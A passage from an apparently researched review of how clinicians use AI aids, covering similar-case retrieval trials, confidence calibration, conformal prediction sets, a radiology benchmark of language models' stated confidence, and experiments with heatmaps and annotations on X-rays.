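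Three further trials used versions of Similar Patient Search, a Siemens product that shows cases and reference text for diseases resembling a marked region. They are reported in three papers: *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021), *AI co-pilot* (Haubold, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025). The table's figures for the 2023 trial come from Böttcher and colleagues' summary of it.

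| Trial | Readers | Score without retrieval | Score with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 medical students | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 35.7% | 46.4% |

The enormous gains in the 2021 trial probably owe a lot to its design. Pogarell and colleagues used only patients whose diagnoses were in the database, and counted an answer as correct if any of up to three suggested diagnoses was right. Böttcher and colleagues let their residents consult other sources even without retrieval, which is closer to normal practice. One of the two improved from 5 to 8 correct out of 14, while the other stayed at 5. (Their abstract gives a rise to 53.6%, but that figure comes from different patients.)

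The reference text may also account for some of the benefit. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, one radiologist's accuracy on 104 written questions rose from 51% to 68% with retrieved reference text and no similar cases. A trial could separate the effect of the text from that of the images by giving one group the text alone and the other group both.

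The Siemens product did not consistently save time either. According to Böttcher and colleagues, the residents in the 2023 trial took 34% longer per case when they began using it, but only 7% longer in the second half of their cases. In Böttcher and colleagues' own study, residents spent less time on the scan and more time looking things up, and their total time did not change significantly.

### A comparison with ordinary reference tools

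Better evidence comes from research outside lung imaging. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked 36 radiologists to read eight MRI scans each, four with retrieval available and four without. Half had the tool for their first four scans and the other half for their last four. Nobody read the same scan twice, and everyone could use Google and radiology reference sites throughout.

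Accuracy was 63.2% without the tool and 73.6% with it (p = 0.049), and reading time was about the same. The result is only just significant, but memory can't explain it, and the tool was compared with what radiologists already use. Rumberger and colleagues also report larger gains when they compare readings by the references radiologists actually consulted. Those comparisons are less reliable because radiologists chose what to consult, and may have chosen differently for easy and difficult cases.

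Most of the radiologists had little or no experience with this kind of scan, and the groups were too small to establish which level of experience benefits most. The best evidence that retrieval helps readers at several levels of experience is still in lung CT. One source is the 2022 trial by Choe and colleagues. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026) lists another, a 2025 trial with nine readers and 100 cases in which accuracy and agreement improved across experience levels.

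### Letting pathologists define similarity

Two images can be similar in ways that don't matter for the diagnosis. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) therefore built a system that let pathologists adjust the search, described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. Pathologists could crop the image to one gland, select useful results to find more like them, or move a slider to request more or less of a feature such as fused glands.

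To make a slider, the team trained a simple classifier to separate the vectors of images with the feature from those without it, which gives a direction in the vector space. Moving the slider shifts the patient's vector in that direction, and the software searches for the images with vectors closest to the new point.

Twelve pathologists each graded six prostate images, three with the adjustable system and three with an ordinary list of similar images. On Cai and colleagues' trust questionnaire, the pathologists rated the adjustable system's capability at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary list. Diagnostic accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = 0.55), though the study was too small to detect a modest difference. The study didn't measure whether the extra trust was justified, and because both versions used retrieval, it can't show whether retrieval itself helped.

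Some pathologists used the tools to test the search. When it returned an unexpected diagnosis, they removed the part of the image they thought had skewed the results and searched again. If the diagnosis then disappeared, they had some reason to think the software had been responding to an irrelevant feature.

The same tools can also falsely reassure clinicians. Fused glands help distinguish grade 4 prostate cancer from grade 3. A pathologist who suspects grade 4 and searches for cases with more fused glands will tend to get more grade 4 cases, whatever her patient has. Some participants took a growing number of matching cases as a sign that they were right, and Cai and colleagues warn that this could lead to confirmation bias.

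### When similar cases provide a real check

When the same network diagnoses a lesion and retrieves similar cases, five retrieved melanomas do not independently confirm a diagnosis of melanoma. If the network mistakes a mole for a melanoma because the mole is unevenly coloured, the mole's vector will probably lie among those of unevenly coloured melanomas, so the network will retrieve those. A dermatologist can still compare the images, and might notice that the retrieved melanomas all have an irregular border that her patient's lesion lacks.

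This check depends on the reader seeing which differences matter, and on similar-looking scans sharing a diagnosis, which they don't always do. In *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT*, retrieved lung scans scored an average of 4.37 out of 5 for visual similarity. In a separate test, retrieved cases matched the patient's interstitial lung disease status 94% of the time when the patient had the disease, but only 64% of the time when the patient didn't.

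Rare diseases make the problem worse. If a database contains only three cases of a disease, they can never form a majority of seven neighbours, even if the software finds all three. Diseases missing from the database can't appear in the results. In an example from Choe and colleagues' trial, described in AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, four readers initially gave wrong diagnoses, including smoking-related lung disease. All four switched to the correct diagnosis after seeing three cases of it. But the database held only four diseases, and smoking-related lung disease was not among them, so if the patient had had it, the readers would still have seen three cases of something else.

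The same difficulty can arise with healthy patients. The database in Böttcher and colleagues' trial contained no normal scans, so it could return only scans showing disease. The residents still recognised all the normal scans, but a subtle or doubtful abnormality would be a harder test.

The stored diagnoses can also be wrong. Tissue examination confirmed just over half of the diagnoses in the Zurich database, and the rest relied on follow-up, expert consensus or specialised microscopy. Spada and colleagues argue that a visually similar case can mislead unless its diagnosis is reliable. Readers can't judge that reliability from the picture, so the display would have to show how doctors confirmed each diagnosis.

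None of these trials deliberately showed readers misleading similar cases to test whether they would follow them, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Rumberger and colleagues say they did not evaluate harm from confusing or irrelevant cases. Accuracy was lower with the tool for 9 of their 48 patients. For three of those nine patients, two of the three radiologists working without the tool were right, but none of the three using it were. With so few readers per patient, these differences could be due to chance. Rumberger and colleagues also found no clear link between how well retrieval worked for a disease and how accurately radiologists diagnosed it.

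An experiment could settle much of this by showing readers retrieved cases that all have the same wrong diagnosis, and varying how closely those cases resemble the patient's image. Readers who compare the images should reject the wrong diagnosis more often when the resemblance is poor, while readers who only count diagnoses would follow it equally often either way.

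## Studies of stated confidence and uncertainty

A clinician who sees how confident the AI is in a diagnosis could use that to decide whether to follow it or keep her own reading. This works only if the AI is right more often when its confidence is high. That depends partly on where the confidence figure comes from, because people use "confidence" for three different quantities.

### Three quantities called confidence

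The figure may be a calibrated probability, which the developers have checked against patients' actual diagnoses, or a raw score. The last step in most diagnostic networks converts internal scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%. These look like probabilities, but nothing in the calculation makes them match observed frequencies. They are often too high because training keeps rewarding the network for raising the percentage on a correct answer, even after it gets that image right. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses a score of this kind, the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer, for 2,548 questions about chest X-rays. As the title indicates, the models could get some answers right without relying on the image, so a high score may reflect how common a finding is rather than anything in the patient's X-ray.

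Finally, a language model can include a statement of confidence in its answer, such as "90% sure" or "4 out of 4". The model generates this statement the same way as the rest of the text, and it may not match the probability the model computes for its answer. A display that reads "Confidence: 90%" could show any of the three quantities.

### Recalibration and its limits

Developers can often correct a misleading score without retraining the AI. They collect data on patients with known diagnoses, find how often the AI was right at each score, and display that frequency instead. In the earlier example, Model B gave a score of 99% to a group of patients of whom 80% had the disease, so its recalibrated display would show 80%.

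When outputs vary continuously, developers usually fit a curve. One common choice is

log(new odds) = a + c × log(old odds)

Here *a* shifts all the probabilities up or down, and a value of *c* below 1 pulls extreme ones toward the middle. With *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, an output of 99% becomes 91% and one of 80% becomes 67%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Developers can recalibrate words too, by checking how often answers marked "high confidence" are right. In the lung nodule study by Ewals and colleagues, only 38% of the malignant classifications marked "high confidence" were right, so the number was far more informative than the word. To test whether wording itself matters, researchers could give one group of clinicians calibrated estimates in words and another group the same estimates in numbers.

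A recalibrated score can fail at another hospital because the base rate differs. Model A was calibrated on patients of whom 27% had the disease. Suppose a clinic uses it where only 5% do, and that sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same in both places. An output of 80% has a likelihood ratio of about 10.8, so it corresponds to a probability of 36% at the new clinic. An output of 40% corresponds to about 9%. If the clinic knows its own base rate, it can correct the scores by multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor (about 0.14).

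That correction fails if the images also differ. A new scanner might make healthy lungs look cloudier. More healthy patients would then get an output of 80%, and the likelihood ratio would fall by an unknown amount. The clinic would then need its own set of confirmed cases. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) suggests continuous recalibration as new clinical data arrive, but leaves the method to future work.

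### What language models' stated confidence is worth

The RadLE 2.0 test, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measures whether language models signal uncertainty when they are likely to be wrong about a scan. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". In the main index, RadLE-C, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

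Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 on the index, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists in accuracy, but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5 on the index, so it must have been worse at matching its confidence to its answers. Open-weight models and models built for medicine did poorly. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

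The index mixes accuracy with confidence. Two hypothetical models could each be able to diagnose 100 of the 200 cases correctly. One that gives full confidence every time would score 0, because its gains and losses cancel. One that gives full confidence on those 100 cases and answers "I don't know" on the rest would score 1,000. A third model whose confidence matched its accuracy just as well, but which could diagnose only 60 cases correctly, would score 600.

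The scoring may not reward careful grading of confidence either. If a correct answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every confidence level, the expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

points at stake × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, so a model would maximise its score by claiming full confidence on every such answer and answering "I don't know" otherwise. It would gain nothing by distinguishing an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance. RadLE-C therefore tests mainly whether a model abstains when it should, whereas a radiologist who sees a confidence of 3 out of 4 needs to know how often the model's answers at that level are right.

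As of mid-2026, the evidence gives clinicians good reason to discount high confidence from most of these models, though that could change quickly. In the first version of the test, released in September 2025, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had surpassed radiology residents.

### Chest readers with a strong and a weak model

RadLE 2.0 tests models alone. A Seoul National University Hospital team studied how readers respond to models and published the results in *Radiology* in August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases. They worked first without help and later with one of two randomly assigned models, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*.

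| Setup | Model | What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | GPT-5 | Clinical details and a radiologist's description of the images | 76% |
| Low accuracy | GPT-4o | Clinical details and the images themselves | 27% |

AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%. But the two setups also used different models, so some of the difference may be due to GPT-5.

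The researchers looked for factors associated with "adequate" interaction between reader and model. This presumably means that the reader accepted a correct suggestion or rejected a wrong one, although neither account defines the term. The odds ratios were 3.82 for model confidence and 2.06 for reader expertise, meaning that the odds of adequate interaction were multiplied by those amounts for each one-unit rise in the factor. Confidence isn't necessarily more important than expertise, because one unit of confidence may be a much larger step than one unit of expertise.

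Confidence mattered less for experts, with an odds ratio of 0.79. This is probably an interaction term, which would mean that the odds ratio of 3.82 shrinks by about a fifth with each step up in expertise, not that high confidence made experts do worse.

The researchers randomised which model a reader used but only observed its confidence. A model may be more confident when a case has obvious features, which would also make the case easier for readers. They might have handled those cases just as well without seeing the model's confidence. In describing the design, RT Medical mentions that readers saw diagnostic options and written rationales, but does not mention a confidence rating. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that confidence identifies the cases where readers and models work well together, but weak evidence that displaying it helps. A direct test would show different readers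 the same suggestion with different stated confidence.

Each one-step increase in rationale quality was associated with lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but higher odds of accepting a wrong one (1.71). For a reader who rejects 30% of correct suggestions and accepts 30% of wrong ones, a one-step increase would reduce the rejections to about 25% but raise the acceptances to about 42%. This could still be worthwhile with a model that is usually right, but it would not be with the model that was 27% accurate.

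In one case, a 50-year-old woman with a mass in her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model incorrectly suggested synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. The model suggested the correct diagnosis, and its rationale scored 5. Three of five readers had initially chosen a different diagnosis, but all five ended up with the correct one.

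Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were readers who were more confident in their own answers (0.80). Neither expertise nor confidence was randomised, but a specialist would plausibly notice when a fluent argument doesn't fit the scan. The cases came from a Korean teaching collection, so they were probably harder and more unusual than everyday work, and the readers may have had more reason than usual to rely on the model.

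### A model trained to recognise uncertainty

Developers can also train a language model to indicate when the evidence doesn't support a firm diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes one such model, ConfiDx, built on LLaMA 3.1, and reports a test of it with medical experts on 200 cases. Experts who used it improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertain cases and by 26.3% at explaining the uncertainty, but their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate.

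This is surprising, because a disagreement between ConfiDx and an expert was a useful sign of error. ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of the experts' 38 wrong first diagnoses but only 14 of their 162 right ones, so when the two disagreed, the expert was wrong two-thirds of the time. One possible explanation is that a disagreement gives experts a reason to look again but doesn't reliably give them the right answer. On its own, ConfiDx was less accurate than the experts. Better recognition of uncertainty may still be valuable if it leads doctors to order another test, which this experiment didn't measure.

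### How prediction sets work

A prediction set replaces the confidence figure with a list of diagnoses that the AI can't exclude. The list might contain one diagnosis for a clear case and four for a difficult one. Conformal prediction is the usual way to build these lists. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) defines validity, the method's central property, to mean that the probability of the set containing the truth equals a level the user has chosen.

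*Fatty liver classification via risk controlled neural networks* describes the method in two stages, which also apply to the skin lesion model mentioned at the start. Suppose a developer has 99 lesions with known diagnoses that the network didn't see in training.

In the calibration stage, she notes the percentage the network gave to each lesion's correct diagnosis and ranks these percentages from highest to lowest. To cover 90% of future patients, she takes the 90th on the list, say, 8%.

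In the prediction stage, the software lists every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 8%. For the example lesion, the network gave 70% to melanoma, 12% to an ordinary mole, 9% to basal cell carcinoma and less than 8% to each other diagnosis, so the set is {melanoma, mole, basal cell carcinoma}. If it had given 97% to a mole, the set would be {mole}.

If the new patient's lesion comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. When it is, the network has given its correct diagnosis at least 8%, so that diagnosis is in the set. This guarantee doesn't require the network's percentages to be calibrated, because a badly overconfident network would get a different cut-off.

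### Why the guarantee doesn't apply to each patient

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* interprets an example set {B, D} at the 95% level to mean that the disease is B or D with 95% probability. This is too strong for an individual patient, because the 95% describes how often the procedure produces a set containing the true disease across many patients, and that rate can be much lower for some of them.

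| Group | Patients | Correct diagnosis in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lesions | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Unusual lesions | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A dermatologist who can see that a lesion is unusual should expect the software's set of possible diagnoses to omit the correct one about half the time, even though the sets include the correct diagnosis at the stated rate across all lesions.

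Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group or diagnosis, but they need enough cases of each. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests whether the available data support claims about severe errors. At an error limit of 5%, it certifies overall claims for a COVID-19 dataset and for ISIC, a collection of skin images, but finds inadequate support for a claim about the squamous cell carcinoma subgroup. At 1%, it certifies no claims, and the data would have been insufficient even if they had contained no errors. To be 95% sure that an error rate is below 5%, developers need 59 cases with no errors, and for 1% they need 299. They need more if they make several claims at once.

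Dividing patients into smaller groups can't guarantee coverage for each individual patient, however small the groups are. In general, a method that makes no assumptions about the data can't promise 90% coverage for every kind of patient without producing lists too long to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) cites work by Barber, Candès and colleagues on this limit and presents a method meant to narrow the gap between group and individual coverage.

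The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might collect, so true coverage at a hospital with a small set can be well below 90%. With 19 calibration patients, about one hospital in twelve would have true coverage below 80%. With 99, fewer than one in a hundred would. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee is usually stated as holding for any sample size, inexperienced clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small.

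### Whether prediction sets help people decide

A set of possible diagnoses can include the right one even when the AI's first choice is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the sets contained the correct label for 79.7% of misclassified samples. For one breast cancer patient, the set listed three categories that differed in their status for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. This difference would prompt a doctor to order another test. However, a set that listed every category would always contain the correct label, so the 79.7% figure means little unless the size of the sets is also known.

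Prediction sets can also include diagnoses that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets from three conformal methods with several experts' labels for the same cervical samples. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, whereas calibrated probabilities lead directly to a decision when the harm from each kind of error is known. The set {melanoma, mole, basal cell carcinoma} doesn't show that melanoma is by far the most likely diagnosis. A set without melanoma can be worse, because software with a cut-off of 8% would leave out melanoma at a probability of 7%. A cautious doctor might well want to remove that lesion.

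The best experiments on how people use prediction sets did not involve clinicians, so they are indirect evidence. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. This suggests that a list whose length varies with the AI's uncertainty is more useful than a standard top three, but it doesn't show that a list is better than a single label or a row of percentages.

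*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared prediction sets with a single label and with lists of the top few answers. On easy images, people who saw prediction sets were no more accurate than those who saw the other displays, and sometimes less. Prediction sets helped somewhat on images unlike those the AI had trained on, especially when the sets were short. If clinicians respond similarly, prediction sets would be most useful for unusual cases, but their coverage guarantee is least dependable there.

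Research with clinicians is at an earlier stage. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) apply the method to heart tracings and argue that the effect of presentation on physicians still needs study. UCSF has registered a randomised vignette study of whether showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty, or updating its output continuously, improves their diagnostic accuracy and trust. Some radiologists may prefer not to see uncertainty figures. One interviewed for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) thought developers had to set cut-offs but didn't have to show radiologists the numbers.

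### Information about the AI's track record

A display can show clinicians how well the AI performs in general instead of giving a confidence figure for each case. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* by surveying 420 US family and internal medicine physicians in 2023 and early 2024. Their SMART (sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial) design presented a story in stages and randomised one detail at each stage.

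The physicians read about a fictional tool called MedAssist and a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of depression or ADHD. Half read five sentences about how the hospital used the tool and which records it drew on. The other half also read where its developers had built it, what data they had trained it on and its AUROC. The tool then either placed the patient at the 52nd percentile for "compatibility" and didn't recommend treatment, or placed her at the 95th percentile and recommended it.

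The extra information had no significant effect. It raised agreement with "I am confident in this decision" by 0.14 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.07 after correction for multiple tests). It barely changed whether physicians thought the tool had improved their confidence or the care they gave. Physicians with previous exposure to AI rated both improvements about 0.3 points higher, but exposure wasn't randomised, so the difference may reflect who chooses to use AI.

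Kim and colleagues measured opinions about an imaginary patient, with no correct answer to compare them against, so the study can't show whether the information helped physicians tell good advice from bad. There is little reason to expect that it would, because a model's AUROC is the same for every patient and doesn't indicate whether a particular recommendation is sound.

Information about similar cases may be more useful. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing its overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. For example, if a display showed that the AI had been right on 22 of 40 similar lung nodules, a radiologist could see that a confidence of 95% was unreliable for this kind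 of nodule. Wang doesn't identify the participants as clinicians, so this evidence is also indirect. Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people for their opinions.

### Withholding uncertain output

A system can also hide the AI's output when it is likely to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would be better for many chest X-rays, because showing mid-range probabilities did harm. But they assumed that radiologists would read these cases as if they had no AI.

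*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested the effect of hiding some of an AI's predictions from clinicians. The clinicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions for patients who could have several conditions at once, and the researchers randomised them to see the AI's predictions with or without some hidden. Hiding predictions reduced the loss of overall diagnostic and treatment accuracy caused by inaccurate AI.

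Hiding uncertain outputs also changed how clinicians traded false alarms against missed conditions, which suggests that a hidden output can still affect their decisions. A doctor who sees a high probability of heart failure and a blank for pneumonia might think the blank means pneumonia is unlikely, when it only means that the AI is unsure. A hospital that hides uncertain outputs would need to check which errors become more common, as well as whether accuracy improves. It could also test whether a message such as "no reliable estimate for pneumonia" leads to fewer missed cases than a blank.

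## Experiments that add heatmaps, boxes or visual reasons

Software can protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes by hiding doubtful outputs, or by showing what an output is based on so that they can check it against the image. If an AI reports pneumonia and its heatmap is brightest over the patient's shoulder, the radiologist has good reason to ignore that finding. But this works only if the explanation tends to look wrong when the answer is wrong, which depends on how the software generates it.

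### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common way to make a saliency map. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 29 studies that tried to explain the output of skin cancer models. The three most common methods were Grad-CAM, an earlier version of it, and similar-case retrieval.

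An image-recognition network passes a picture through many layers of filters. The last layer produces a stack of small grids, often 7 cells by 7. Each grid records how strongly one learned feature, such as a spiky edge, appears in each part of the picture. The network then combines the grids into a score for each diagnosis.

Grad-CAM works backwards from one of these scores, usually the score for the AI's top diagnosis. For each grid, it calculates how much the score would rise if the values in the grid rose slightly, and averages the result over all the cells to get a weight. Features that favour the diagnosis get positive weights, and features that count against it get negative ones. The software then adds up the weighted grids, cell by cell:

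map = max(0, w₁ × grid₁ + w₂ × grid₂ + …)

The maximum replaces any negative total with zero. The software then enlarges the map to the size of the picture and colours it so that the cell with the highest total is brightest.

A hypothetical network has two features and four cells. The features have weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for the "malignant" score, and 0.2 and −0.1 for the "benign" score.

| Part of the image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total for "malignant" | Brightness | Total for "benign" | Brightness |
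|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −0.6, set to 0 | 0% | −0.2, set to 0 | 0% |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.2 | 29% |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Lower right | 4 | 1 | 1.7 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% |

### What the map leaves out

A radiologist could not tell the two maps apart, although they explain opposite diagnoses. Feature 1 raises both scores, perhaps because it responds to any lump, so both maps are brightest where the lump is. If the AI mistakes a cancer for a benign lump, its map may therefore be centred on the cancer. The map looks sensible because the AI used the right part of the image, even though it drew the wrong conclusion.

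The colours also don't show how strong the evidence is, because the software sets the brightness relative to the highest total. If every total were a hundred times smaller, the map would look the same. The map leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, as in the upper left cell. Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers about 2% of the picture, so the map can't trace the outline of anything small.

Chanda and colleagues call the main problem the interpretability gap, meaning that a map shows where the AI found something relevant but not what it found. Suppose a map highlights the lower left of a skin lesion, and a dermatologist sees a feature of melanoma there. She will assume that the AI used the same feature, but it may have used a ruler or a surgical skin mark in that area because these were common in its training pictures of melanoma. Her finding then seems to confirm the AI's reasoning when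 it doesn't. If she finds nothing relevant in the highlighted area, she can't tell what the AI responded to.

A sensible-looking heatmap is evidence for the diagnosis only if such heatmaps accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of an AI's right answers come with a sensible heatmap, and so do 80% of its wrong ones. A sensible heatmap then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for the answer being right, so it provides almost no evidence. An odd heatmap has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which is more useful, but only 20% of the wrong answers would come with one.

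An odd map doesn't prove that the AI's answer is wrong. Some of the most accurate mammography models draw on large areas of the breast as well as the lesion itself, so a map that spreads beyond the lesion may reflect something real. The map can also be inaccurate. Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard Medical School compared seven saliency-map methods with radiologists on ten common chest X-ray findings. All seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not reliable enough to validate an AI's individual decisions, as Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports.

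Chanda and colleagues also describe a more radical response from other researchers, who would drop explanations and rely on thorough testing of the model. Testing measures how often a model is right, but a clinician also has to make a decision about each patient. Only experiments with clinicians can settle whether visual explanations help with that decision.

### Annotations beside correct advice

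The simplest experiment shows clinicians the same advice with and without a mark on the image. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) did this with 222 physicians, who were either radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was always correct. Some of the advice came with an annotation on the X-ray showing where the condition was. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or an experienced radiologist. They analysed only six cases because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to annotate, and a technical fault removed the annotation from another.

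Annotations improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.4% (p = 0.12). These results don't establish that non-radiologists benefited more than radiologists, although the paper's title stresses the benefit to non-radiologists. On the hardest case, annotations seemed to help the radiologists substantially too.

The benefit may also be smaller for advice from an AI. In Gaube and colleagues' statistical model, annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to a radiologist. The estimates imply a factor of about 1.3 when it was attributed to an AI. For a typical non-radiologist on a typical case, annotations would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from about 85% to 93% with the radiologist label, and from about 92% to 94% with the AI label. The difference between the two factors was not statistically significant,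 so it could be due to chance. Still, the evidence that annotations improve on AI advice alone is weaker than the main result suggests.

Physicians who weren't radiologists also rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale. Annotations had no clear effect on anyone's confidence.

Because all the advice was correct, a physician who accepted it blindly would have had a perfect score. The annotations could have helped people verify the diagnosis or just made them more willing to accept it. Researchers need to include some wrong advice to distinguish between these effects.

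### Boxes compared with prototype images

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) did include wrong advice in their experiment with 220 US physicians, most of them still in training. Of the 220, 132 were radiologists and 88 specialised in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, apparently from the same set of cases Gaube and colleagues used, with advice from a fictional AI called ChestAId. The advice was correct on six cases and wrong on two, in random order.

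Half of the design varied the explanation that came with the advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a prototype, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with text saying that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray. Three radiologists made these explanations by hand to imitate a good AI.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with prototypes |
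|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% of 583 readings | 85.3% of 723 readings |
| Wrong | 23.6% of 191 readings | 26.1% of 238 readings |
| Both, if 75% of advice is correct | 75.5% | 70.5% |

The last row uses the formula for overall accuracy, with q = 0.75. Physicians were about five percentage points more accurate with boxes, and the entire gain came from cases where the advice was correct.

When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy with and without boxes did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). A rough 95% interval, which treats the readings as independent, runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Accuracy under wrong advice was lower with boxes in four of the eight cases and higher in the other four. If the small observed difference were real, boxes would still give better overall accuracy unless the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time. If boxes made accuracy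 under wrong advice 11 points worse, they would still give better overall accuracy whenever at least 60% of the AI's advice was correct.

This makes boxes look clearly better than prototypes for chest X-rays, but there are two reasons to be careful about why. First, a correct box shows physicians where the abnormality is, whereas a prototype leaves them to search for it. One of the X-rays showed a rib fracture, which is easy to overlook. With correct advice, 64% of physicians got it right if they saw a box and 46% if they saw a prototype. Much of the gain may have come from saving physicians that search, rather than from any insight into the AI's reasoning.

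Prinster and colleagues also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so their results could mean that boxes help, that prototypes do harm, or both. Gaube and colleagues' experiment suggests that marks on the image help a little when the advice is correct.

The missing comparison matters even more for wrong advice. Physicians got roughly three-quarters of those cases wrong, but some of them would have been wrong without the advice. More than a third missed the rib fracture even when the AI correctly reported it and showed them where it was. The physicians examined each X-ray before seeing the advice but didn't record a diagnosis at that point, so the experiment can't show how many abandoned a correct one.

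### Confidence, expertise and "simple trust"

ChestAId's advice also came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. Prinster and colleagues chose these figures at random, so advice marked 94% was no more likely to be correct than advice marked 65%. The figures might still look well calibrated, because their average was close to the 75% of advice that was correct.

The AI's stated confidence seems to have influenced the physicians. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with prototypes only if the stated confidence was at least 80%, in which case their odds of a correct diagnosis were about five times as high. For radiologists given correct advice, boxes had a clear advantage over prototypes only when the confidence was below 80%, where they roughly tripled the odds. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence are especially persuasive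 to non-experts, while experts are especially sceptical of prototypes when the AI is unsure.

However, the explanations also changed with the AI's confidence. To make the AI realistic, the radiologists who prepared them drew tighter boxes when confidence was high and chose less typical prototypes when it was low. A radiologist who rejected correct advice at 67% may have been put off by an unconvincing example image rather than by the percentage. The interaction was also only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04). It would be premature to design different displays for radiologists and other doctors on this evidence.

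Prinster and colleagues propose a measure called "simple trust" to explain the results. It combines agreement with speed and is meant to capture how far physicians rely on advice without checking it. Quickly adopting the advice gives a high positive score, quickly departing from it gives a large negative score, and deciding slowly gives a score near zero. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was correct or wrong.

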